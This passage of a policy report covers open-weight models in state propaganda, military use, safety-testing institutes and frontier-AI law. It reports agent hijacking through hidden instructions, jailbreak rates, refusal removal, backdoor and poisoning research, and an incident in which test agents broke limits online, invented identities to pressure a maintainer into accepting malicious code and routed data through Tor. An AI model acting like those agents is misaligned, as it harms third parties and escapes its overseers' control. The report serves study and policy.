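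Icard and colleagues also found apparent traces of the model's instructions or mistakes in 238 articles, or 9 per cent. Some are doubtful, such as an English invitation to subscribe, which could come from a website template. In one unmistakable case, the model appended a ten-point checklist confirming that it had condemned President Macron, criticised Ukraine's leaders and written positively about Putin.

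According to the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for Dougan's AI servers. In November 2026, hackers published data from his devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his work. A man whom earlier media reports place in the GRU's Unit 29155 regularly sent him proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. These payments strengthen the link to the GRU, but they came before Llama 3 existed, so they don't show who paid for the AI servers.

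### What controls on the newest models would change

At 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes. Kimi K3 is 350 times as large. Suppose that 300 websites each publish ten articles a day, that an article takes 1,000 tokens, and that one graphics card produces 50 tokens per second. The card then needs

300 × 10 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 60,000 seconds,

or about 17 hours, to write a day's output for the whole network. Export controls on data-centre chips can't prevent this. Nor would it help to withhold new weights, because the operators already have a model that is good enough.

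A newer model would mostly improve the quality of the content. Recorded Future thinks that the methods people use to uncensor a model can make it worse at following instructions, which may be why CopyCop's articles contain so much leftover text from the model. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes. It could also run fake accounts as an agent or argue with people one at a time.

Even persuasion may not require a large model. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training in persuasion could make a small Llama model about as persuasive in conversation as a much larger commercial one. But the participants had agreed to talk to an AI about politics, whereas an influence operation first has to get people's attention, which is usually harder.

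### Iran in the 2026 war

No published evidence ties Iran's wartime propaganda to an open-weight model. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) covers January to June, including the war with the United States and Israel that began on 28 February. It concludes that AI very likely sped up what Iran was already doing and did not give it new capabilities.

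The clearest effect was on propaganda. Explosive Media, a group that says the Iranian government is a customer, made animated videos mocking President Trump with Lego characters. With AI, it could finish a two-minute video in about a day. Iranian diplomats' accounts, which also posted AI-generated memes, received nearly a billion views in 50 days. These were official accounts posting during a war, so their view count is weak evidence of what a covert campaign could achieve.

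In cyber operations, Iranian groups used AI to research industrial equipment, write malicious code and compose convincing emails. The only language models the study names are ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed. In several other cases, researchers inferred the use of AI from features of the code, such as emojis, that don't show whether the model was self-hosted.

Iran has had FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, for domestic surveillance since 2019, and very likely used it against the protests of January 2026. An Iranian company licensed the finished software from its Russian maker rather than adapting published weights.

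Iran's use of AI on the battlefield remains unconfirmed. Before the war, Iranian commanders advertised AI in their missiles, drones and boats, but they did not mention it in their wartime statements about missile strikes. No published examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June identified AI components. Russia used an Iranian-designed Shahed drone with a Jetson Orin module in Ukraine in 2025 and reportedly supplied Iran with drone technology during the war, so Iran could have had such drones. Long internet blackouts limited what outsiders could learn.

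Iran may well host its own models, since it can't openly buy access to American ones. The study simply provides no evidence either way.

### What a company can see

Operators in Russia and China still use ChatGPT, although OpenAI doesn't offer it there. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that wrote posts for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A separate Russian user wrote articles for African news websites under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who apparently doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that reached ChatGPT through VPNs and used it to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

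These operators would have little reason to risk exposure by using OpenAI's models if their own models could do everything as well. OpenAI can read their prompts, so it knows that the Burke operators wrote in Russian and told the model to hide any sign of it, and that a Rybar user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. Investigators can also search the internet for text that a model produced. In the Burke case, a few AI-written posts led them to the rest of the operation.

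OpenAI can refuse requests, ban accounts and pass information to other companies, but it can't take down an influence operation's websites or stop its operators from switching to another model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

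The user's reports also said that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not verify this claim, and saw it only because someone with access to self-hosted models still preferred ChatGPT for editing. China is a producer state, but any state can download those two models. CopyCop's use of a model was revealed by notes the model left in its articles. A more careful operator with a better model might leave no such clues.

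As with cyberattacks, the public record therefore probably under-counts self-hosted use. Suppose 20 operations use hosted models and 20 use their own, and investigators identify the model in 60 per cent of the first group but only 10 per cent of the second. The record would then contain 12 hosted cases and two self-hosted ones, so self-hosting would appear to account for about 14 per cent of operations when its true share is half. Nobody knows the real figures. Self-hosting doesn't hide the campaign itself, though. Researchers can still find fake websites through their registrations and servers, and fake accounts through their behaviour.

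### How many people do these campaigns reach?

Researchers often rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A campaign in category 1 stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. In category 3 it reaches several communities on several platforms, in category 4 the mainstream media pick it up, and in category 5 prominent people repeat it. Category 6 is for campaigns that lead to a policy response or call for violence.

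| Operation | Language model | Category |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop (Russia) | Self-hosted, probably Llama 3 | Usually 3–4, previously 5 |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles (Russia) | ChatGPT | Low 4 |
| Rybar (Russia) | ChatGPT | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | ChatGPT | Low 3 |
| US data centres and tariffs (China) | ChatGPT | 1 |

CopyCop, the self-hosted operation, has the highest rating, but its model is probably not the reason. It has a network of pro-Russian influencers who spread its stories. One of its greatest successes came in 2023, months before Meta released Llama 3, when American politicians repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought two yachts.

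The Rybar case is close to an experiment. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts each posted one. Views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for an account with over 600,000. Since the same model wrote both tweets, the difference was probably due mostly to the accounts' existing audiences.

Most covert campaigns reach few people. The videos OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi had at most four views each. According to the Chinese user's own reports, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026) found that fake media reports from the Russian campaign Matryoshka reached hardly anyone before German state elections in September 2026.

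There are exceptions. During the Iran war, 47 fake accounts received over 40 million views for AI-generated scenes of American military funerals and distressed soldiers, according to the analytics company Cyabra. But a view can last a second, and neither view counts nor the Breakout Scale measures whether anyone changed their mind.

### Could propaganda contribute to a catastrophe?

A false report is most dangerous during a nuclear crisis, because leaders may have to react before they can check it. In the best real example, which needed no AI, a fake news site claimed in December 2016 that an Israeli defence minister had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and nothing further happened, but the two countries were not in a crisis at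 the time.

After Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber bases in June 2025, two CopyCop websites published a fake story citing supposedly leaked NATO intelligence about an enormous Russian retaliation against Ukrainian cities. Two other pro-Russian networks spread the story, although one version ended with a model-generated note about the rewrite. There is no evidence that any government believed it.

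A fake may fail even when leaders notice it, if they can quickly check whether it is true. On 1 March 2026, during the Iran war, Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*, and an AI-generated video of the ship in flames circulated. President Trump publicly accused Iran of using AI for disinformation. The US Navy knew the condition of its own ship. A government with few satellites and poor communications, by contrast, might need hours to find out what had happened at a distant base.

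Some operators may want to frighten the public about nuclear war. The headline of Dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), about the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, quotes the aim of creating a "nuclear psychosis". Such fear could make a war more likely, or less likely if frightened voters press their government to avoid a confrontation.

Fakes could also make people ignore real warnings. During the June 2025 fighting, a Hebrew-language account called Attack Alarm posed as an Israeli missile-warning service. In 2026 it dropped the pretence and spread pro-Iranian content. Recorded Future reports no case of anyone missing a genuine alert because of it. The harm from anti-vaccine campaigns is also unclear. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly disparaged a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines during the Covid pandemic, but no one has measured how many people the campaign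 dissuaded from taking it.

The evidence that propaganda has reduced support for AI rules is the weakest. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts complaining that AI data centres raise household electricity bills. OffSeq's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia*, a brief summary on a security website, describes false stories about earthquake risks and power cuts at a planned American-Armenian data centre. Both campaigns opposed AI infrastructure, not safety rules, and if anything they might have slowed AI development. OpenAI builds data centres, so it has an interest in linking opponents of data centres to China. If politicians came to see criticism of AI as foreign propaganda, that could hurt support for regulation more than the posts themselves, most of which hardly anyone saw.

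A small audience limits the harm that false stories can do to elections and public opinion, but in a crisis a fake may need to convince only one minister or intelligence officer. Language models make it easy to publish the same false story on several websites in several languages, so that it seems independently confirmed. Recorded Future warns that this may fool AI systems that read the web, and Dougan has said publicly that he wants to influence them. Intelligence staff who use a model to summarise foreign news could then receive the false story without visiting the fake websites.

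## Can these states test the models they adopt?

Most states without frontier compute could measure how well a downloaded model summarises foreign news or writes code, but far fewer could find out whether it is dangerous. Britain can test published models for danger, and Japan has begun to do so, but no state is publicly known to have released a safety test of a model that its own armed forces adapted.

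### What a serious test needs

Testers need experts in each danger. Hacking specialists have to build a simulated network for the model to attack, and a virologist has to judge whether its advice on a failed experiment would work. To measure uplift, testers must also run trials with human participants, and there is still no agreed way to do this. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that runs CAISI, asks for comments on a draft guide by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

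Computing power is a smaller problem. In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published the results of a test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. The test took about 74 hours of running time and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A ministry with enough servers to run the model could afford to repeat such a test every month.

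But a test can easily go badly wrong. On the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, while the older GLM-5.2 scored 2.80. The testers found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly to do with whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and its score rose to 8.34 with the same weights. If the institute had stopped after the first attempt, it would have missed the model's strong exploit-building skills.

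Some of the tests should be private. ExploitBench is public, and the institute cautions that GLM-5.3 may have been trained on the flaws it tests and their fixes. A state that wants private tests like CAISI's has to write them itself, preferably in its own language, and keep them from the contractors who supply its models.

Testers should also test versions of the models with the safeguards removed. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals in place, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared soon after its release. Apart from OpenAI, few developers have reported testing such a version before release.

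### Why a military version needs its own test

An army will often change a model before using it. It may compress the weights to fit its servers, remove refusals so the model will discuss weapons, fine-tune it on manuals, and connect it to secret files and software tools. Any of these steps can change how the model behaves.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter, as Z.ai apparently does for its own customers, and checked for the effects of this mild compression by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. An army with few chips might use 4 bits, which CAISI's check doesn't cover.

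Fine-tuning can do more damage. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions with nothing obviously harmful in it, and the share of harmful requests the model carried out rose from 0.3 to 16 per cent. An army may not mind losing the refusals, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. Fine-tuning on military manuals might make a model more likely to recommend force or less likely to express uncertainty, and a test of the original model would not detect either change.

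Rare errors are hard to rule out even with the right version. If a model answers 1,000 test questions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 per cent,

the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. A headquarters that asked 2,000 questions a day could then get six serious errors a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 questions with no errors. If an officer took five minutes to check each answer, that would be 25,000 hours of work, or about 15 years for one person. The army would have to repeat at least part of this after each round of fine-tuning. Even then, the result would apply only to questions like those in the test, and a nuclear crisis would raise others.

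Armies publish almost nothing about their own versions of these models. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT, a military version of Llama, wrote that it outperformed models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this.

### Which states have testing institutes

Britain's AISI is by far the best equipped of these bodies. The funding and staffing figures below come from government announcements, mostly from 2024 and 2025, so some are probably out of date.

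| State | Testing body | Money and staff | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Many tests of closed and open-weight models |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff, with plans to expand | Exploit tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | A safety test of a model from the Korean company Kakao |
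| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at a university | S$50 million for the whole centre | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Canada | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute | C$50 million over five years | Mostly research |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other partners | About ₹205 million ($2.4 million) for all "safe and trusted AI" work in the national AI programme | Mostly research projects |
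| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing agencies | No separate budget at launch | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute | – | Joint tests with other institutes |

None of these bodies can force a developer to change a model. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the European Union's AI Office can act on its findings. AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the closed models that companies choose to submit. It can download open-weight models without permission, so its lack of legal powers limits it less in testing them, but it can't withdraw the copies of a model it finds dangerous.

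An institute would help more if it could stop its own government from installing a model that had failed a test. Japan has something close to this for civilian purchases, with one check before a system goes into use and another after a major model update. Several of the other governments publish advice instead. Singapore's free toolkits, for example, name specific attacks to try on a model, but using them is voluntary.

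Few governments ask for the most difficult tests. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues collected, only two mention studies of uplift, one from the EU and one from AISI. Four mention testing whether people can stop or override a system. Three of those are in a framework for the government of New South Wales, Australia, and the fourth is in Indian guidelines.

The institutes cooperate through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain and France were the only founders among the seven nuclear-armed states without frontier compute. The other five are India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. China, Brazil and the Gulf states were not founders either.

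In its first joint exercise, in 2024, the network tested Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on its ability in several languages and on whether it invented facts that were not in a given text. In the second, members tested two open-weight models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The languages included Korean and Farsi, but not Russian, Urdu or Hebrew. In the third, in 2025, members tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The institutes mainly learned how to get comparable results from the same test. None of the exercises covered biological weapons or military decisions.

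### What testers have published about the main open-weight models

Developers vary in how much they report about their models' safety. Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025 with no public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had published only a scheme for moderating users' inputs, as Özcan and colleagues noted that July. DeepSeek included some safety tests in the supplement to its *Nature* paper in September 2025. In these tests, R1 was much less safe without the separate filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

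Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, report that the company added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who hosts the model can leave out the screening and monitoring, and the training proved weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

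CAISI has published the most detailed outside tests. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

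Hijacking is a bigger concern than jailbreaks for a state that hosts its own model. The state can remove the model's refusals anyway, but a hijacked agent follows the instructions of the state's enemies. Open-weight models seem to have become harder to hijack. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept refining its attacks did hijack it, but needed more attempts than with the other open-weight models.

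METR, a non-profit based in California, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete on its own half the time. It tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models this way and found that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about level with frontier models from late 2024. These estimates are weak evidence of whether a model is safe, but a state could use them to judge how much unsupervised work a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group has limited capacity and tests some models late or not at all.

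### Are the American tests partial?

A foreign government has some reason to distrust CAISI. NIST's description of the centre under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international standards among its tasks. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Eric Hartford, who makes the uncensored Dolphin models, objected that the evaluation presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat without showing any backdoor or spyware.

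Some of CAISI's comparisons favour American products. When it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and warns that Z.ai's hosted service might have given different results. This is unfair to Z.ai as a comparison of two commercial services, but realistic for a ministry choosing between renting an American model and hosting a Chinese one.

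The measurements of ability look more trustworthy. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, Z.ai reported 8.7 and the Japanese institute 8.34. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one, which could explain much of the difference. Z.ai's figure is also higher than the Japanese one, so CAISI's higher score need not mean that an American agency exaggerated how dangerous a Chinese model is. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. A small state can therefore reasonably rely on CAISI's scores while ignoring the politicians' commentary.

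### Hidden behaviour in downloaded weights

Even a careful buyer may miss behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Political bias is the easiest such behaviour to find. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, about topics on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An Indian intelligence officer who tried the model in English might think it fairly neutral, and then use it on Chinese documents, where it may be more biased.

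A developer can also train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made it harder to detect, because it then appeared only with the exact trigger.

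Outsiders may be able to plant triggers as well. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether this holds for models as large as Kimi K3 or for more harmful behaviour, but most open-weight developers train on far more web text than they can check by hand.

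Models can also write insecure code without anyone planning it. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19 per cent of the time in ordinary requests, and 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of political training and not deliberate sabotage. A tester would need about 400 requests of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, and would probably never run the comparison without already suspecting that mentioning Tibet mattered.

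Searching blindly for a trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10¹⁶ four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years. Having the weights helps, because testers can then examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers later showed that a simple detector based on this activity could predict almost perfectly when Hubinger's models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and real cases might leave weaker traces. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find in certain simple kinds of model.

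In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A ministry that downloads Qwen has an intermediate level of access, with the weights but not the data. It would also need people who can do this kind of research, and there are few outside a handful of countries.

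There is no public proof that any major open-weight model contains a deliberate backdoor, but this isn't very reassuring because few testers publish searches for one. CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors in foreign systems, but none of the benchmarks it described for GLM-5.2 tests for them. A cautious army can limit the damage from a backdoor by checking a model's code with ordinary security tools and keeping the model off networks where a trigger could arrive from outside.

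### Testing can itself do harm

In July 2026 AISI discovered that models it was testing had attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which seven models attempted simulated network attacks over 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

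In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

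The agents were trying to solve their assigned task. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also broke the limits in runs without this mistake. It is unclear how far they understood that their targets were real.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected the problem only because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An institute with 30 staff and weaker monitoring might not have noticed.

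The consequences could be worse for a military tester, because a rival might mistake an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. An army can reduce this risk by disconnecting the test from the internet, but it then learns less about how the agent would behave online. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Smaller institutes could adopt the practices NIST has published for handling incidents during training and testing.

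### Could small states share the results?

Governments that download the same model don't each need to test it. A state without an institute can read CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 or the Japanese report on GLM-5.3 for free, and the results apply to its own copy as long as it uses the model in much the same way. Shared results can also be published early. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch and a few days before the weights were due, though they ran only a selection of hacking tests.

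If institutes shared the work, smaller ones could test what nobody else will. Kenya could concentrate on Swahili and India on Hindi, and both could use existing tests. AISI provides Inspect, the software CAISI used for some of its GLM-5.2 tests, for free, and a defence ministry can run it on a closed network without telling anyone.

Sharing does not work for classified uses. An army will not send a rival, or even most allies, a model fine-tuned on its war plans, and publishing the model's weaknesses would show enemies how to fool it. Close allies might share some results privately, but Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no obvious partner for tests of nuclear decision-making, so each would have to rely on a team inside its own defence ministry. France is better placed than most because its defence ministry has its own AI agency and a classified supercomputer, but its testers still work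 for the ministry that wants to use the system.

A secret test also has no outside result to check it against. When GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, the Japanese testers had good reason to suspect their own set-up because they knew others had found the model to be strong. A military team that got a reassuringly low score for a secret model would not have that reason to doubt it.

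## Do rules for frontier developers miss this risk?

Laws on frontier AI mostly miss the risk from armies that adopt published models. They put duties on the company that trains or releases a model, but not on a defence ministry that downloads it, fine-tunes it and installs it in a command post. They can still reduce the risk indirectly, because a developer that has to test for dangerous abilities gives everyone else some warning before those abilities spread.

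### One model, from training to military use

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model with 32 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes

6 × 32 billion × 60 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A company publishes a model's weights. An army in another country downloads them, fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of manuals and old intelligence reports, and uses it in a headquarters. The table shows who has a duty at each of these steps under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and Chinese rules. The two American laws share a column because they impose similar duties above the same threshold.

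| Step | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large developer, above 10²⁶ operations: publish and follow a safety framework | Developer, above 10²⁵: notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks | Developer serving the Chinese public: use lawful training data |
| Release | Developer, above 10²⁶: publish a report on the model | Developer: publish some documentation; above 10²⁵, also test the model and report serious incidents | Developer serving the Chinese public: security and content checks; possibly an export licence under draft rules |
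| Download | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody abroad |
| Fine-tuning | Only someone who uses over 10²⁶ operations | Only someone who uses over a third of the original training compute | Nobody abroad |
| Use by an army | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody abroad |

The model in this example meets only the European threshold, because its training used about a ninth of the operations needed for the American laws to apply. But the European duties apply to the company in Beijing, not to the army.

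### The American state laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Only large developers can be fined under the law, up to $1 million per violation.

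The law covers open weights. It counts a model as deployed if the developer lets others modify or copy it, so a developer that publishes the weights must file the report. But a developer can report only the incidents it discovers, and it can't see what happens on an army's servers.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a model writes a misleading intelligence summary that convinces a general that an attack is coming, that doesn't clearly fit any of these three categories, even if many people die as a result.

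New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also defines a "person" as an individual or a non-governmental organisation, so a foreign army would apparently not count as a developer even if it trained a frontier model from scratch.

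An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended Act doesn't mention distillation. This omission matters for open-weight models because a company could copy abilities from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations while using far fewer itself.

Illinois has become the third state with a law regulating frontier developers, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, but Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on rules based on published safety frameworks.

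Congress could override all three state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years, and that one safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. That blocking power is stronger than anything in the state laws, though it would still apply only to developers, and the federal government would struggle to use it against a company in China.

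### The European and Chinese rules

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

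The EU could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

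A developer that releases an open-weight model under a free licence and doesn't charge for it can skip some of the documentation, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that models with systemic risk don't qualify for this exemption. The company in the example must therefore run the same tests as a closed developer. However, the EU's most specific instructions are in a voluntary code of practice, and no Chinese developer was among its first signatories in August 2025. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but that doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

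The AI Office may also hear about problems late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during tests in July. If an agent on an army's own servers did the same, the army might not disclose it publicly at all.

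China's main binding rules on language models date from 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies must train on lawfully obtained data, and they need a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules were written largely to control content, and they exempt those who develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Moonshot has to follow them for its own chatbot, but a foreigner who downloads the weights has no duties under them. A safety framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. Beijing's draft export controls could change what companies may publish, but they wouldn't control what a foreign army does with a model it already has.

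### Fine-tuning and military use

A company that substantially changes somebody else's model can take on a developer's duties under EU law. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) set the threshold by compute, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says a modifier crosses it only "in exceptional circumstances", by using more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the AI Office relies on them when it enforces the Act.

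The army's billion tokens take

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

A third of 10²⁵ operations is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 17,000 times the computation needed to fine-tune the model on a billion tokens. To reach that threshold, the army would have to fine-tune it on about 17 trillion tokens, as much text as K2-Horizon's developers used for their whole main training run. A server with eight H200 chips can do the computation for a billion tokens in about 17 hours at 40 per cent utilisation, although full fine-tuning may need the memory of several servers.

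The Commission set a high compute threshold so that ordinary companies could adapt models without hiring lawyers. That is sensible for a firm that trains a chatbot on its product catalogue, but compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes very little fine-tuning.

SB 53 also leaves out nearly everyone who fine-tunes. It defines a frontier developer by how much compute that person used or intends to use, so someone who fine-tunes a model with 2 × 10²⁰ operations is very probably exempt. This isn't certain, because the law adds later training to the original run when it calculates a model's compute, which could suggest that anyone who changes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer.

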